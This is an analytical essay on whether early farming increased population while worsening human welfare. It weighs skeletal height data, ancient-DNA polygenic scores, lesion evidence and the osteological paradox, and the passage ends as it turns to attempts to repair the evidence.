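# Did Neolithic farming raise population while lowering welfare?

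## The claim and what it would take to show it

The farming transition is the change from living on wild food to depending on crops and herds. Until about 12,000 years ago, every human community consisted of foragers, people who live by hunting, fishing and gathering. Farming has since replaced foraging in most of the world. Perhaps ten million people were alive when farming began, and more than eight billion are alive now.

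Scholars long treated the adoption of farming as an escape from hunger. A rival account, developed from the 1960s onward, holds that farming increased the population while making people's lives worse, and that people then could not return to foraging because there were too many of them to live on wild food. Much of this may be right, but the account combines several claims that need different evidence, and people who argue over it often have different foragers, farmers and centuries in mind.

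### When and where farming began

*Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) dates the beginnings of farming to between 12,000 and 11,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended. It counts at least 11 regions where people started farming independently. *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2014) suggests there may have been more than 20. The regions include Southwest Asia, China, New Guinea, West Africa, Mexico, South America and eastern North America. Most domestication took place in two periods, from 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago.

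Farming began separately in many places, which helps in testing the claim. If health fell wherever people took up crops, farming itself is the obvious explanation. If it fell in some places but not in others, the crop, the crowding or the kind of society probably made the difference.

The change was also slow. Fuller and colleagues distinguish cultivation, in which people work the soil and tend plants, from domestication, in which the plants come to differ from their wild relatives over many generations, and from agriculture, an economy based mainly on cultivation. Centuries or millennia could separate one from another. The ripe ear of a wild cereal shatters and drops its seed, while a domesticated ear holds its grain until someone harvests it, and so depends on people for sowing. Harvesting with a sickle favours plants that hold their grain, because the harvester takes that grain home. Larson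 and colleagues report that this one trait took roughly 2,000 to 4,000 years to become universal in wheat, barley and rice.

Dependence on the crops could take even longer. In eastern North America, people had domesticated several seed plants by 4,500 to 4,000 years ago but began choosing them over wild nuts only within the last 2,000 years. In the Ñanchoc Valley of Peru, people were eating a range of crops about 2,000 years before they dug irrigation ditches.

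Some specialists reject the view that cereal remains show slow domestication. *When half is more than the whole* argues that growth in seed size reflects later crop improvement and is a poor guide to domestication itself. Still, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, see opinion shifting towards models of slow, unplanned domestication, though without agreement on how long the decisive period lasted.

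The broadest overview of the spread of farming, as opposed to its origins, is *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (Stephens, Fuller and colleagues, 2019), which collected the judgements of 255 archaeologists on 146 regions. They judged that 6,000 years ago people practised at least a little shifting cultivation in 42% of the regions, but that it covered more than 1% of the land in only about 14%. Continuous cultivation covered more than 1% of the land in 12 regions at that date and in 65 by 2,000 years ago. In 1850 foraging still extended over more than 20% of the land in about a quarter of the regions. The percentages are rough, and they rest on less expertise for Southeast Asia and for Central and West Africa than for Europe.

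Many societies also stayed between foraging and farming for a very long time. In *Low-Level Food Production*, Smith (2001) objects to sorting societies into foragers and farmers and treating those that fit neither group as being in a brief transition. The Hopewell societies of eastern North America, which flourished around 2,000 years ago, grew maize and at least seven native seed crops, although one scholar had presented them as a model of complex foragers. In the north-east Baltic, according to *Parallel worlds and mixed economies*, incoming farmers and local foragers kept separate ways of life for at least a millennium after domestic animals arrived.

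Two thousand years is 80 generations of 25 years each, so it is hard to imagine that anyone in the regions where farming began weighed it against foraging and knew what the choice involved. The change could be much more abrupt where migrants brought a full set of already domesticated crops and animals.

### From progress to "worst mistake"

The phrase "Neolithic Revolution" comes from the Australian archaeologist V. Gordon Childe, who wanted to rescue the idea of progress during the Depression. In *Man Makes Himself*, Childe (1936) thought it unscientific to ask whether humanity had progressed, because the answer depends on who gives it, and he preferred something that could be counted. In *The Urban Revolution*, Childe (1950) used "revolution" for the culmination of an economic and social change that came with a dramatic rise in population, which would show as a bend in the population graph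 if anyone had kept the figures. Farming met this test, and he ranked it as a "higher stage" than the life of foragers, whom he called savages, using nineteenth-century vocabulary. He knew that the change was gradual; Smith quotes him calling it "the climax of a long process". But the graph would bend whether the extra people ate well or badly, and the later argument is largely about that difference, which Childe's test does not measure.

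Fieldwork in the 1960s challenged the idea that foragers lived in misery. The anthropologist Richard Lee lived among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, called Bushmen in older books, and reported that they fed themselves adequately on a short working week. Another anthropologist, Marshall Sahlins, used such reports to describe foragers as "the original affluent society", first at a 1966 conference and then more fully in *Stone Age Economics* (1972). He argued that people can satisfy their wants by producing much or by wanting little, and that foragers were well off because they wanted little.

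Jared Diamond's magazine essay *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race* (1987) gave the argument its most famous form. Diamond accepted that evidence from the Kalahari could not settle the matter, since today's foragers have lived beside farmers for thousands of years. He turned to studies of skeletons, including work by researchers who edited a 1984 survey of disease at the origins of agriculture, and concluded that farming had brought most people worse food, more infection and harder labour, while a small elite lived off the rest.

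Diamond then had to explain why people would have accepted farming if it made them worse off. He argued that population growth trapped them. Forager populations rose slowly at the end of the ice age, and some bands responded by growing food. They had plenty for a while, until their numbers caught up with the harvest. By then there were too many of them for neighbouring foragers to resist. As he put it, "a hundred malnourished farmers can still outfight one healthy hunter". Foragers survived only on land that farmers did not want.

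The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought this story to a far larger audience in *Sapiens*, published in English in 2014. He called the agricultural revolution history's biggest fraud and joked that wheat had domesticated humans. He keeps Diamond's idea of a trap and contrasts more sharply the success of a species, measured by its population, with the experience of its members.

### Five propositions

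The claim comes apart into five propositions, and each can be true or false separately.

1. Numbers rose: farming regions came to hold many more people than foragers had.
2. Individual lives got worse: the typical early farmer fared worse than the typical forager before.
3. Farming caused both changes.
4. People could not go back to foraging, even if they would have preferred it.
5. Farming spread because it enlarged the groups that practised it.

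Almost nobody, including Childe and Diamond, disputes that population rose. The size of the increase depends on the place. Childe estimated that ordinary land in native North America supported at most 0.1 foragers per square mile. He put farmers at just under 2 per square mile at most in North America before Columbus, and at 30 or more on Pacific islands. Compared with the forager figure, that is nearly 20 times as many people per square mile in North America and at least 300 times as many on the Pacific islands. Diamond used a round figure of 100 times.

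Causation is much harder to establish, and Diamond's essay describes it running both ways. He quotes the archaeologist Mark Cohen, who held that most foragers took up farming only when they had to, because there were already too many of them. If Cohen is right, population growth came first and farming was partly its result. Some archaeologists attribute disease to crowding rather than to crops. Diamond calls this a chicken-and-egg argument, because crowding encourages farming and farming encourages crowding. He may be right about the history, but sedentary fishing villages and thinly scattered gardeners both existed, and comparing them can separate the effect of living close together from the effect of eating grain.

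Few peoples returned to foraging, but this is poor evidence that they could not, because a population that liked farming would also have stayed with it. Stephens and colleagues describe the replacement of foraging as largely irreversible over the long term, but they also note local reversals in numerous regions. To show that farmers were stuck with farming, one needs to know how many people the wild food nearby could have fed and who already held the land.

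*Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* raises the possibility that farming spread because it promoted reproduction. This could be true whether farmers were miserable or thriving, and evidence that their lives got worse would not prove it. Neighbours might have copied farmers to have food for feasts or a reserve against bad years and regretted it later, with group size playing no part.

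### Which foragers, which farmers, which centuries

Diamond's essay compares living Bushmen with their farming neighbours, Ice Age skeletons from Greece and Turkey with skeletons from around 3000 BC, and the earlier dead at Dickson Mounds, a burial site in Illinois, with people who farmed maize intensively there from about AD 1150. All three comparisons favour the foragers, but they test different things.

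The Kalahari comparison is between foragers and farmers living at the same time, but its foragers live on land that farmers left to them, in a world that farmers and states have reshaped. Diamond argues that this makes it more impressive that they live so well, but they may not resemble anyone who lived on a rich river delta before farming. Foragers varied widely. Childe noted that fishing peoples on the Pacific coast of North America reached more than one person per square mile and built winter villages of several hundred, so they were closer to some farmers than to a Kalahari band.

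The Greek and Turkish skeletons span too long a period to isolate the effect of farming. By 3000 BC people in the region had been farming for several thousand years, and towns, metalworking and rulers had also appeared. Any difference between the earliest and latest skeletons is the combined effect of everything that happened in between.

Dickson Mounds looks much cleaner because it allows a before-and-after comparison at one place. But people in eastern North America had domesticated crops more than 3,000 years before the switch to maize, so those whom Diamond describes as "hunter-gatherers" may well have been growing some of their food. If so, the site provides useful evidence of what happened when a mixed economy narrowed to one staple, but it doesn't show that foragers became less healthy when they took up farming.

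The choice of period can even reverse the answer. Diamond himself says that the first farmers enjoyed a period of abundance and that their descendants were worse off once the population had caught up with the food supply. Bones from the first few generations of a village might therefore show an improvement and bones from five centuries later a decline, and both readings would be correct. Extending the period to the present changes the comparison again, since people in rich countries now live far longer than any known foragers. Diamond replies that these people are a global elite, and asks whether the reader would rather be a peasant farmer in Ethiopia or a Bushman in the Kalahari. That is a fair objection to judging farming by rich countries alone, but a choice between two lives in 1987 cannot show what happened to the average life over ten millennia. The claim is easiest to test for the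 first few thousand years of farming in a given region, before industry and modern medicine.

### Health and welfare

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Health is one part of welfare, and the part that leaves marks on bone. Nobody can measure welfare directly, so researchers use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for it. Adult height is a common one. Researchers infer from short bones that a person ate poorly or was often ill in childhood, from this that their health was poor in general, and from poor health that their life was worse. Any of these inferences can fail, and writers on the subject tend to give little attention to the last.

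Welfare is hard to assess partly because philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Some judge a life by how it feels to the person living it, others by whether people get what they want, and others by goods such as friendship or freedom, which they consider valuable regardless of how a person feels. Sahlins's case for foragers is about the satisfaction of wants, and bones provide little evidence of that. Freethought Blogs' *Agriculture was a mistake* (2016) rightly objects that Diamond never defines "mistake" or explains what a successful species would look like. Diamond's essay moves from diet and disease to despotism and the status of women as though they all belonged on one scale.

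Some of Diamond's own facts show how health and welfare can diverge. A forager mother on the move must carry each toddler until the child can keep up, so she spaces her births about four years apart. A farming mother can stay put and bear a child every two years. Diamond points out that the extra pregnancies drain her health, but that doesn't settle whether she would have counted the larger family as a loss. And if more of her children died, the height of those who grew up doesn't measure her grief.

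Violence and domination also make it harder to judge whether farming lowered welfare. In Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, an economic historian argues that farming certainly brought more inequality, but that foragers may have suffered just as much murder, rape and kidnapping. He could not judge whether life had become better or worse overall.

Skeletal evidence is still important. Chronic hunger and infection reduce welfare on any sensible view, so a large decline in health across many regions would put the burden of proof on anyone who thought early farmers were better off. A small or patchy decline would leave the question open, because more secure food stores or less violence could outweigh it.

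## Did early farmers grow up shorter?

Many claims that farming made people less healthy rest on adult height. Studies of skeletons have estimated that early farmers were as much as 10 cm shorter than the foragers who came before them. Since 2019 researchers have also been able to compare skeletons with ancient DNA on a large scale. They have done most of this work in Europe, where farming now seems to explain much less of the drop in height than it did before.

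### Why height reflects childhood

When food runs short or illness is frequent, a child's body diverts energy from growth to more urgent functions. Hunger and infection together are among the most powerful causes of poor growth, according to *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016). A child can catch up after a short period of hardship by growing faster or for longer, but long or severe hardship leaves the adult shorter. Bones stop lengthening once their growth plates close, so a famine at age 30 has no effect on height.

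Growth also responds quickly to better conditions. When families move from poor countries to rich ones, their children can be much taller within one generation, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain.

Height alone cannot show whether a short adult had been hungry, ill or both. Adult height is also available only for people who survived childhood. Vercellotti, Justus and colleagues (2014) point out that a population may be tall because its sickly children died young, leaving only the sturdier ones to measure, rather than because conditions were good. Conversely, if frail children survived more often in farming villages, average adult height would fall even though childhood had become safer.

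### From thigh bone to height

Few ancient skeletons are complete enough to measure from head to heel, so researchers usually estimate height from the length of the femur, or thigh bone. They use a regression equation, a formula fitted to skeletons that provide both measurements. Macintosh and colleagues used an equation based on 501 European skeletons. They used the shin bone when a person had no usable femur. The shin bone's length relative to the rest of the body varies more by region than the femur's, so northern and southern Europeans need separate formulas.

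Height estimates from skeletons are rough. *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics*, a review of what ancient DNA can reveal about traits such as height, compares two studies that used the same method but estimated different heights for some of the same individuals. Different bones from one person could also give substantially different estimates.

Random errors in estimating height from bone length mostly cancel out in a large sample, but errors caused by differences in build do not. If foragers had longer legs for their height than farmers, an equation fitted to a mixture of people would overestimate the foragers' heights and exaggerate the gap. Cox, Ruff and colleagues (2019) note in *Genetic contributions to variation in human stature in prehistoric Europe* that legs changed more than trunks in prehistoric Europe, so this is a real possibility. Comparing femur lengths directly avoids converting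 them to heights, but the femur is only part of the leg.

### The evidence from skeletons alone

*Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011) reviewed published skeletal studies from around the world. Height and health declined as people turned to farming, whatever the region or crop, according to *Dawn of agriculture took toll on health* (Clark, 2011), an account from Mummert's university. Mummert called this a "broad and consistent pattern". The review followed up the 1984 survey of disease at the origins of agriculture. Diamond had used work by the survey's editors, one of whom, George Armelagos, also co-wrote the review.

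A drop in height across many separate regions would be strong evidence against farming if the studies showing it were sound. But many of the studies in the review compared a group labelled "foragers" with a group labelled "farmers" as though the first had suddenly become the second, without any way to check whether the two were related. In much of Europe they mostly were not, because migrants whose ancestors came from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, brought farming with them.

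Macintosh and colleagues covered a much longer period, measuring 407 adults who lived in central and south-eastern Europe between about 7100 BC and AD 850. The earliest were foragers of the Mesolithic, the period between the end of the ice age and the arrival of farming. The Neolithic people after them farmed but did not yet rely on metal. The average heights, in centimetres, were as follows:

| Period | Men | Women |
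|---|---|---|
| Late Mesolithic foragers | 171.2 | 157.5 |
| Neolithic farmers | 163.4 | 152.0 |
| Bronze Age | 164.6 | 154.4 |
| Iron Age | 163.5 | 152.8 |
| Early Middle Ages | 166.6 | 158.5 |

The first farmers were shorter than the foragers before them, men by nearly 8 cm and women by more than 5 cm. Macintosh and colleagues describe what followed as 6,000 years of gradual recovery, but men's height did not change significantly at any point after farming began. Women grew taller in the Bronze Age but had lost most of that gain by the Iron Age, and they were not clearly taller than their Neolithic predecessors until the early Middle Ages.

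All 52 foragers in this comparison came from two neighbouring sites in the Iron Gates, a gorge on the Danube in Serbia, where people lived in large, fairly permanent settlements and ate a lot of fish. Macintosh and colleagues acknowledge that these people were not typical European foragers and seem to have been larger than those further west. Most of the farmers lived in central Europe and had very little local forager ancestry. The 8 cm difference is therefore between well-fed fishing people from one stretch of river and farmers of different descent who mostly lived elsewhere.

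### How much of the fall came before farming

Over a longer period, the comparison depends even more on which foragers are used. Cox and colleagues estimate that European men averaged about 174 cm in the Early Upper Palaeolithic, more than 25,000 years ago. While Europeans were still foragers, the average fell by 10 cm, to about 164 cm in the Mesolithic. By the Bronze Age it was about 167 cm.

Neolithic farmers were much shorter than the hunters of the last ice age, but they may have been almost as tall as the foragers they replaced. The Neolithic men whom Macintosh and colleagues measured averaged 163.4 cm. They look stunted next to the Iron Gates men, but they are less than 1 cm below the Mesolithic average of 164 cm, a difference well within the uncertainty of the methods.

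Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, found an early decline in body size well beyond Europe. They arranged 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions by date instead of by labels such as "Neolithic", and found that in most regions people had become smaller before they farmed. In the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, men's height fell between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, then stayed level for about 6,000 years, while women's height hardly changed. In China, height held steady after people domesticated millet and rice, apart from a fall among women in the last 3,000 years.

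Farming may still have made people shorter in some regions. In southern Europe, height declined between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago, a period that includes the arrival of crops, and in South Asia it declined through most of the last 10,000 years. In the Levant, foragers were already settling down and gathering wild grain during the early decline. Settled life or a grain-heavy diet could plausibly explain that decline, but both began there before anyone domesticated a plant.

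### Separating genes from upbringing

A population can be short because its members grew poorly as children or because they inherited short stature. Inherited differences account for about 80% of the variation in height within many modern populations, so average height may change when one people replaces another, even if children eat just as well as before.

A polygenic score is an attempt to measure the inherited part. Geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of living people with their heights and estimate how much each copy of a genetic variant adds or takes away, usually only a millimetre or two. They then add up these effects for one person:

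score = (effect of variant 1 × copies of variant 1) + (effect of variant 2 × copies of variant 2) + …

A genetic score for height adds up the effects of the variants a person carries, counting zero, one or two copies of each. Researchers can calculate this score from ancient DNA. If they also have the person's bones, they can compare the person's height with the height predicted from the score and sex. If farmers are shorter than predicted on average, the variants in the score do not explain the difference, and poor food or illness becomes a likelier cause.

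The method is seriously limited because a score captures only part of what people inherit. Scores explain about 30% of the variation in height among living people of European ancestry, and 10% or less among ancient Europeans. A group that is shorter than its scores predict may simply carry other variants that the scores miss.

The estimated effects of the variants may also be wrong. If northern Europeans were taller than southerners only because they eat better, any variant common in the north would look as though it makes people tall, and an ancient population related to today's northerners would get a score that is too high. Comparing siblings reduces this problem. They grow up in the same home and differ by chance in which variants they inherit, so a difference in height between them is much less likely to come from region or diet. Cox and colleagues re-estimated the effects in about 17,000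 pairs of siblings, though these estimates are less precise.

They then compared scores from 1,071 ancient people with measurements from 1,159 skeletons. Only 12 individuals were in both sets, so they compared averages for each period. The scores and skeletal measurements both fell after the Early Upper Palaeolithic, showed no detectable change from the Mesolithic to the Neolithic, and rose afterwards. The early drop coincided with a large replacement of one population by another, and hardship in the ice age may have contributed to it. Because the scores are weak, Cox and colleagues could not say how much of the change in height was genetic. But they found no sign in the skeletons that the average European farmer was shorter than the average Mesolithic forager.

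### Why two later studies disagree

Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) came to a different conclusion in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*. They compared the estimated height of each of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the height predicted by that person's genetic score. Relative to that prediction, Neolithic people were 3.82 cm shorter than people from before farming (P = 0.040). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time.

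In *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans*, Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues (2025) analysed four times as many people. They compared the femurs of 659 people from western Eurasia whose genomes were already published. The team included Samantha Cox and Iain Mathieson, who had worked on the 2019 study. They found that Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the Mesolithic people before them, and that the difference was at least partly genetic. They think this challenges the idea that height fell systematically when farming began.

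Sample size is one reason for the disagreement. Marciniak and colleagues compared only 23 people from before farming with 46 from the Neolithic. Given how much height varied within each group, their estimated gap of 3.82 cm has a margin of error of about 3.5 cm either way, so the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to more than 7 cm. With a sample this size, an estimated gap also had to reach roughly 3.5 cm to be statistically significant. If the true gap were 2 cm, the study would usually have missed it, and would have detected it only when chance made it look much bigger. A small study whose result only just reaches significance is therefore quite likely to have overstated the effect.

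The baselines also differed. Eight of the 23 people from before farming lived in the Upper Palaeolithic, which began well before the large fall in foragers' height. Micó Pérez and colleagues compared farmers with Mesolithic people, who are a much better guide to what farming replaced.

The earlier result weakened when Marciniak and colleagues added a broad measure of each person's ancestry to their model. The gap shrank to 2.82 cm, with a P value of 0.12, and the difference between Neolithic people and those who came later fell from 2.21 cm to 0.38 cm. They regard this as an overcorrection, because ancestry and the polygenic score partly measure the same thing. European foragers and early farmers also mostly came from different populations, so adjusting for ancestry may remove some of the real effect of farming. The adjusted figure is probably too low if farming stunted children, though the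 unadjusted figure is probably too high if the score missed genetic differences.

The larger study deserves more weight because it included many more people and made a closer comparison. Its result is consistent with some effect of food or disease, since a difference that is partly genetic may also be partly environmental. A small average loss of height among Europe's first farmers is therefore quite plausible, but a typical loss of 8 or 10 cm caused by farming is not.

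Researchers still don't know whether Europe's foragers were genetically taller or shorter than its farmers. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) reported that foragers had been genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. In *Socio-cultural practices may have affected sex differences in stature in Early Neolithic Europe*, Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues got opposite results from the same people, depending on how they built the genetic score for height. Western European foragers had the lowest genetic height of any group with one method and the highest with another, which was based on siblings. If foragers were genetically tall, inheritance explains much of the height gap between them and farmers. If they were genetically short, farmers should have been taller than them, so even a small gap would mean that poor growth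 had reduced farmers' height by more than the gap itself.

The later rise in height is just as hard to interpret. From around 5,000 years ago, people with ancestry from the Eurasian steppe moved into central and western Europe and probably brought genetic variants for greater height. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, which drew on more than 1,600 ancient genomes, attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europe to differing amounts of steppe ancestry. Some of the increase in height after the Neolithic may therefore reflect the arrival of taller people rather than better childhood conditions.

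### Milk and growth

One genetic variant does suggest that food mattered. Most people lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, during childhood, but people with the lactase persistence variant keep it. Micó Pérez and colleagues found that ancient people with this variant were taller by 0.20 standard deviations, which would be about 1.3 cm in the sample that Marciniak and colleagues studied. The variant is not associated with height in living people.

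The most likely explanation is that milk helped children grow when other food was scarce or unreliable, but has little effect on those who already have enough to eat. If so, food was limiting the growth of at least some ancient Europeans, and a variant's effect today can be a poor guide to its effect 5,000 years ago. That is a problem for every polygenic score applied to ancient bones.

Stock and colleagues had already proposed that milk helped people grow taller in central and northern Europe, where height rose as dairying spread. The timing fits only loosely. Men's height in central Europe began to rise about 8,000 years ago, but natural selection favoured the variant that lets adults digest lactose most strongly after about 3,000 years ago. People without the variant could have eaten cheese and yogurt, which contain less lactose, but the hypothesis depends mainly on fresh milk because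 processing breaks down a growth factor in it. Stock and colleagues consider their support for the idea provisional and say that migration, disease or changes in weaning may have contributed.

### Short women in the north

Average heights can also hide large differences among farmers. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues studied the Linearbandkeramik, the first farming culture of central Europe, which they date to between 7,700 and 6,900 years ago. They compared people from north and south of 50 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Prague. Men's femurs were about the same length in both regions, but northern women's were 2 cm shorter than southern women's, which corresponds to roughly 5 cm of height. Men's femurs were about 13% longer than women's in the north and about 9% longer in the south.

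Genes do not seem to explain this. Women's polygenic scores matched men's, and northern scores matched southern ones. This makes it less likely, for example, that northern villages had taken in wives from a genetically shorter population.

Life in the north was harder for everyone. The crops had come from a warmer climate, and chemical traces of diet in the bones suggest that northerners ate less protein. More than half of northerners had tooth enamel defects, compared with about a fifth of southerners. These defects form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's development. Boys and girls had them about equally often, yet only the girls seem to have ended up shorter. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues infer that families or communities favoured boys, perhaps with food or care, which helped them recover.

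The inference is plausible, partly because biology alone would suggest the opposite, since hardship usually harms boys' growth more than girls'. In Neolithic communities around the Mediterranean, men were short but women were not, and men's femurs were only about 5% longer than women's. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues interpret this as the expected pattern where people had no strong preference for sons.

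But nobody has observed the unequal care directly. Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues inferred it by ruling out other explanations, and their sample was too small to show firmly that enamel defects were associated with a greater loss of height in women than in men. Early pregnancy is another possible explanation, because reproduction competes with growth for energy. Macintosh and colleagues add some support for unequal treatment, reporting that Linearbandkeramik women ate less animal protein than men, had worse tooth decay and died younger.

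If girls did receive less food and care, the harm came from that unequal sharing as well as from farming itself. Women in southern villages of the same culture, which also grew crops, were not stunted to the same degree. Farmers may not have invented the inequality, either. In the Iron Gates, where foragers were tall and well fed, men were 8.7% taller than women, compared with 7.5% among the Neolithic farmers whom Macintosh and colleagues measured. Macintosh and colleagues suspect that girls in the Iron Gates may also have had worse conditions for growth.

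## What lesions on bones and teeth can show about health

Skeletal lesions are visible changes that disease, poor nutrition, injury or strain leaves in bones or teeth. They can give more specific evidence about health than adult height can. In many parts of the world, researchers have found more lesions in the skeletons of farmers than in those of earlier foragers. Since 1992, researchers have mainly argued over whether more lesions mean more illness.

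### Four kinds of lesion

Enamel defects are grooves or rows of pits across the crown of a tooth. They form when illness or hunger during childhood interrupts the cells that lay down enamel in layers. Unlike bone, enamel does not renew itself, so a defect lasts until the tooth wears down or falls out. Its position on the crown shows roughly how old the child was when it formed, but the defect does not show whether illness or hunger caused it.

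Porous lesions are clusters of small holes, usually a millimetre or less across, in skull bone that is normally smooth. Specialists call them cribra orbitalia in the roof of the eye socket and cribra cranii on the vault of the skull, or porotic hyperostosis if the marrow space inside the vault has also expanded. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers interpreted the lesions in both places as signs of severe anaemia that began in infancy. Anaemia is a shortage of red blood cells or of haemoglobin, the protein in them that carries oxygen. In response, the marrow expands to make more red blood cells, which can thin the bone above it.

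Most specialists now allow for causes of porous lesions other than iron deficiency. Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*, describe a consensus that nutritional deficiencies, infections and injuries can all produce these lesions, and that those in the eye sockets and on the skull vault have overlapping but different causes. *Iron deficiency anemia, population health and frailty* also lists scurvy, parasites and inherited conditions, but cites researchers who think it premature to dismiss iron deficiency. The cause matters to the case against farming because lesions from a cereal diet short of iron would be due to the crop itself, and lesions from worms or infections would be due to crowding.

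A membrane called the periosteum covers the outside of bones. Infection, injury or inflammation can irritate it into forming new bone, often on the shin. This bone is rough and loosely woven at first, but if the person recovers, it gradually becomes smooth and merges with the shaft. An examiner can therefore often tell whether the process was still active at death, though identifying the disease responsible is much harder.

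Tooth decay begins when bacteria in the mouth turn sugars and starches into acid, which dissolves the tooth. Decay is therefore mainly evidence of diet, but it also builds up with age. A community whose adults lived longer may have worse teeth for that reason alone.

### The 1984 survey

Mark Cohen and George Armelagos edited *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), the survey whose findings Diamond made famous. Its contributors each compared earlier and later skeletons from one region, using much the same markers. Staying within a region makes climate or landscape less likely to explain the result. In a 2011 review, Mummert and colleagues counted declining health in 19 of the survey's 21 societies.

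In Cohen's later summary of the worldwide pattern, tooth decay commonly increased with farming. Porous skulls and signs of chronic infection were almost always more frequent among farmers than among the foragers before them, and enamel defects usually were too. Adult farmers often died younger than adult foragers had, but not everywhere.

Chance is unlikely to explain why health declined in 19 of 21 societies. If decline and improvement had been equally likely, and the societies independent of one another, at least 19 declines would be expected in about one in 9,000 surveys. But this count shows only the direction of change, so a slight decline in a few dozen skeletons counts as much as a large one in several hundred. Researchers also have to combine the markers into one judgment for each society, which is difficult when teeth get worse but shins get better. Reitsema and McIlvaine (2014)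 point out in *Reconciling stress and health* that health is hard to define and measure even in living people.

A much more serious problem is that the same bias could affect all 21 comparisons, in which case their agreement would show only that the bias was widespread.

### Why healthier people can leave sicker skeletons

Wood, Milner and colleagues (1992), in *The Osteological Paradox*, argued that such a bias was likely, for three reasons.

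A growing community has many children and so buries many, even if a child's risk of dying has stayed the same. Average age at death therefore depends partly on the birth rate.

Death is also selective, in that people who died at 20, for example, had probably been sicker than 20-year-olds who survived. *Sex Differences in Frailty in Milan Over the Last 2000 Years* describes skeletal remains as biased towards the least healthy people at each age.

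Finally, people differ in frailty, which *Frailty or resilience?* defines as a person's risk of dying compared with others of the same age. Genes, upbringing and poverty all affect frailty, and most of the difference doesn't show in bone. A skeleton without lesions may belong to someone who was never ill or to someone who died too quickly for the bone to react.

A cemetery can contain more skeletons with lesions because more people survived illness. Suppose 100 children in each of two villages catch the same illness. In village A, 80 die before lesions form and 20 survive with lesions. In village B, only 20 die before lesions form and 80 survive with lesions. Once everyone has been buried in their village cemetery, four times as many skeletons in B will have lesions, making B look far sicker even though more of its children survived.

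A third village, C, makes the problem worse. In this example, every village has 200 children, and those who never fall ill grow up. The illness is as deadly in C as in A, but it strikes 160 children instead of 100.

| | Village A | Village B | Village C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who fall ill | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Die before lesions form | 80 | 20 | 128 |
| Survive with lesions | 20 | 80 | 32 |
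| Never ill | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Adults with lesions | 20 of 120 (17%) | 80 of 180 (44%) | 32 of 72 (44%) |

Children's lives are much better in B than in A, and much worse in C, yet an archaeologist who examined only adults would find the same lesion rate in B and C. For McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, the crux of the paradox is that quite different and sometimes contradictory histories can produce the same set of bones.

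Child graves would distinguish the two villages, since C buried 128 children and B only 20. Real cemeteries are less helpful because small bones decay easily, some communities buried infants elsewhere, and the number of child graves depends on births as well as on the risk of dying.

### Cohen's reply

Cohen published a comment alongside the original article and a full rebuttal in 1997. He accepted that the share of skeletons with a lesion is not the share of living people who had been ill. But he argued that selective death distorts both cemeteries in a comparison, and that the one with more lesions should usually come from the sicker community. In his view, unusual local conditions might reverse the result at one site but could hardly do so at nearly all of them.

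He also cited mummies and preserved faeces, which contain more signs of gut parasites where groups were larger and more settled, and studies of foraging, which suggest that people were moving towards foods that gave less energy per hour of work. He thought that living foragers generally eat better and carry fewer infections than farmers, which should make them more resilient to new stresses.

The first argument is weaker than it looks because adding more comparisons doesn't correct an error they all share. If settled life generally kept sick children alive for longer, lesions would increase wherever people settled. This may have happened. Henry Harpending, one of the paper's co-authors, pointed out that Ju/'hoansi children whose families had settled often looked less healthy than other Ju/'hoansi children but were more likely to survive. Cohen answered that the Ju/'hoansi were not typical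 foragers and that the Hadza of Tanzania were a better model, but this doesn't explain why the settled children survived more often despite looking less healthy.

The markers are also less independent than Cohen's argument requires. A child must survive an illness, or at least live with it for a while, to develop a grooved tooth, a porous skull or a healed shin lesion, so better survival would make all three more common. Parasite eggs avoid this problem because infected people shed them whether or not the infection eventually kills them. Falling returns from foraging are also independent of the bones, but they reflect effort more than health, since people can make up for a low return by working longer.

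A better defence of Cohen's view is the size of some of the increases in lesion rates. Suppose that illness stayed equally common and only survival improved. If half of the sick had already been living long enough to form lesions, even perfect survival could only double the lesion rate. The rate could quadruple only if no more than a quarter had been living that long.

According to Diamond's essay, the maize farmers at Dickson Mounds had nearly 50% more enamel defects than the people before them, three times as many bone lesions from infection and four times as many cases of porotic hyperostosis (porous skull bones). Better survival could easily explain the increase in enamel defects. But for it to explain the increase in porous skulls without any increase in illness, at least three-quarters of affected children must have died before lesions formed in the earlier population, and almost none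 in the later one. Such a large improvement is unlikely in a maize-growing village without medicine. Differences in the ages of the dead, or in how quickly lesions healed, could account for some of the gap, but the simplest reading is that people at Dickson Mounds became sicker as they came to depend on maize.

The same calculation weakens the survey's main count of 19 societies out of 21, because the count doesn't separate modest increases in lesions from large ones. Slightly better survival could explain a modest increase, but probably not a large one.

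### Attempts to repair the evidence

Many researchers have acknowledged the osteological paradox without changing their methods. McFadden and colleagues note that authors often raise it to explain a surprising result, but much less often when the bones fit their expectations. Using it this way lets researchers keep the conclusion they expected even when the evidence seems to contradict it. Some researchers, however, have changed their methods.

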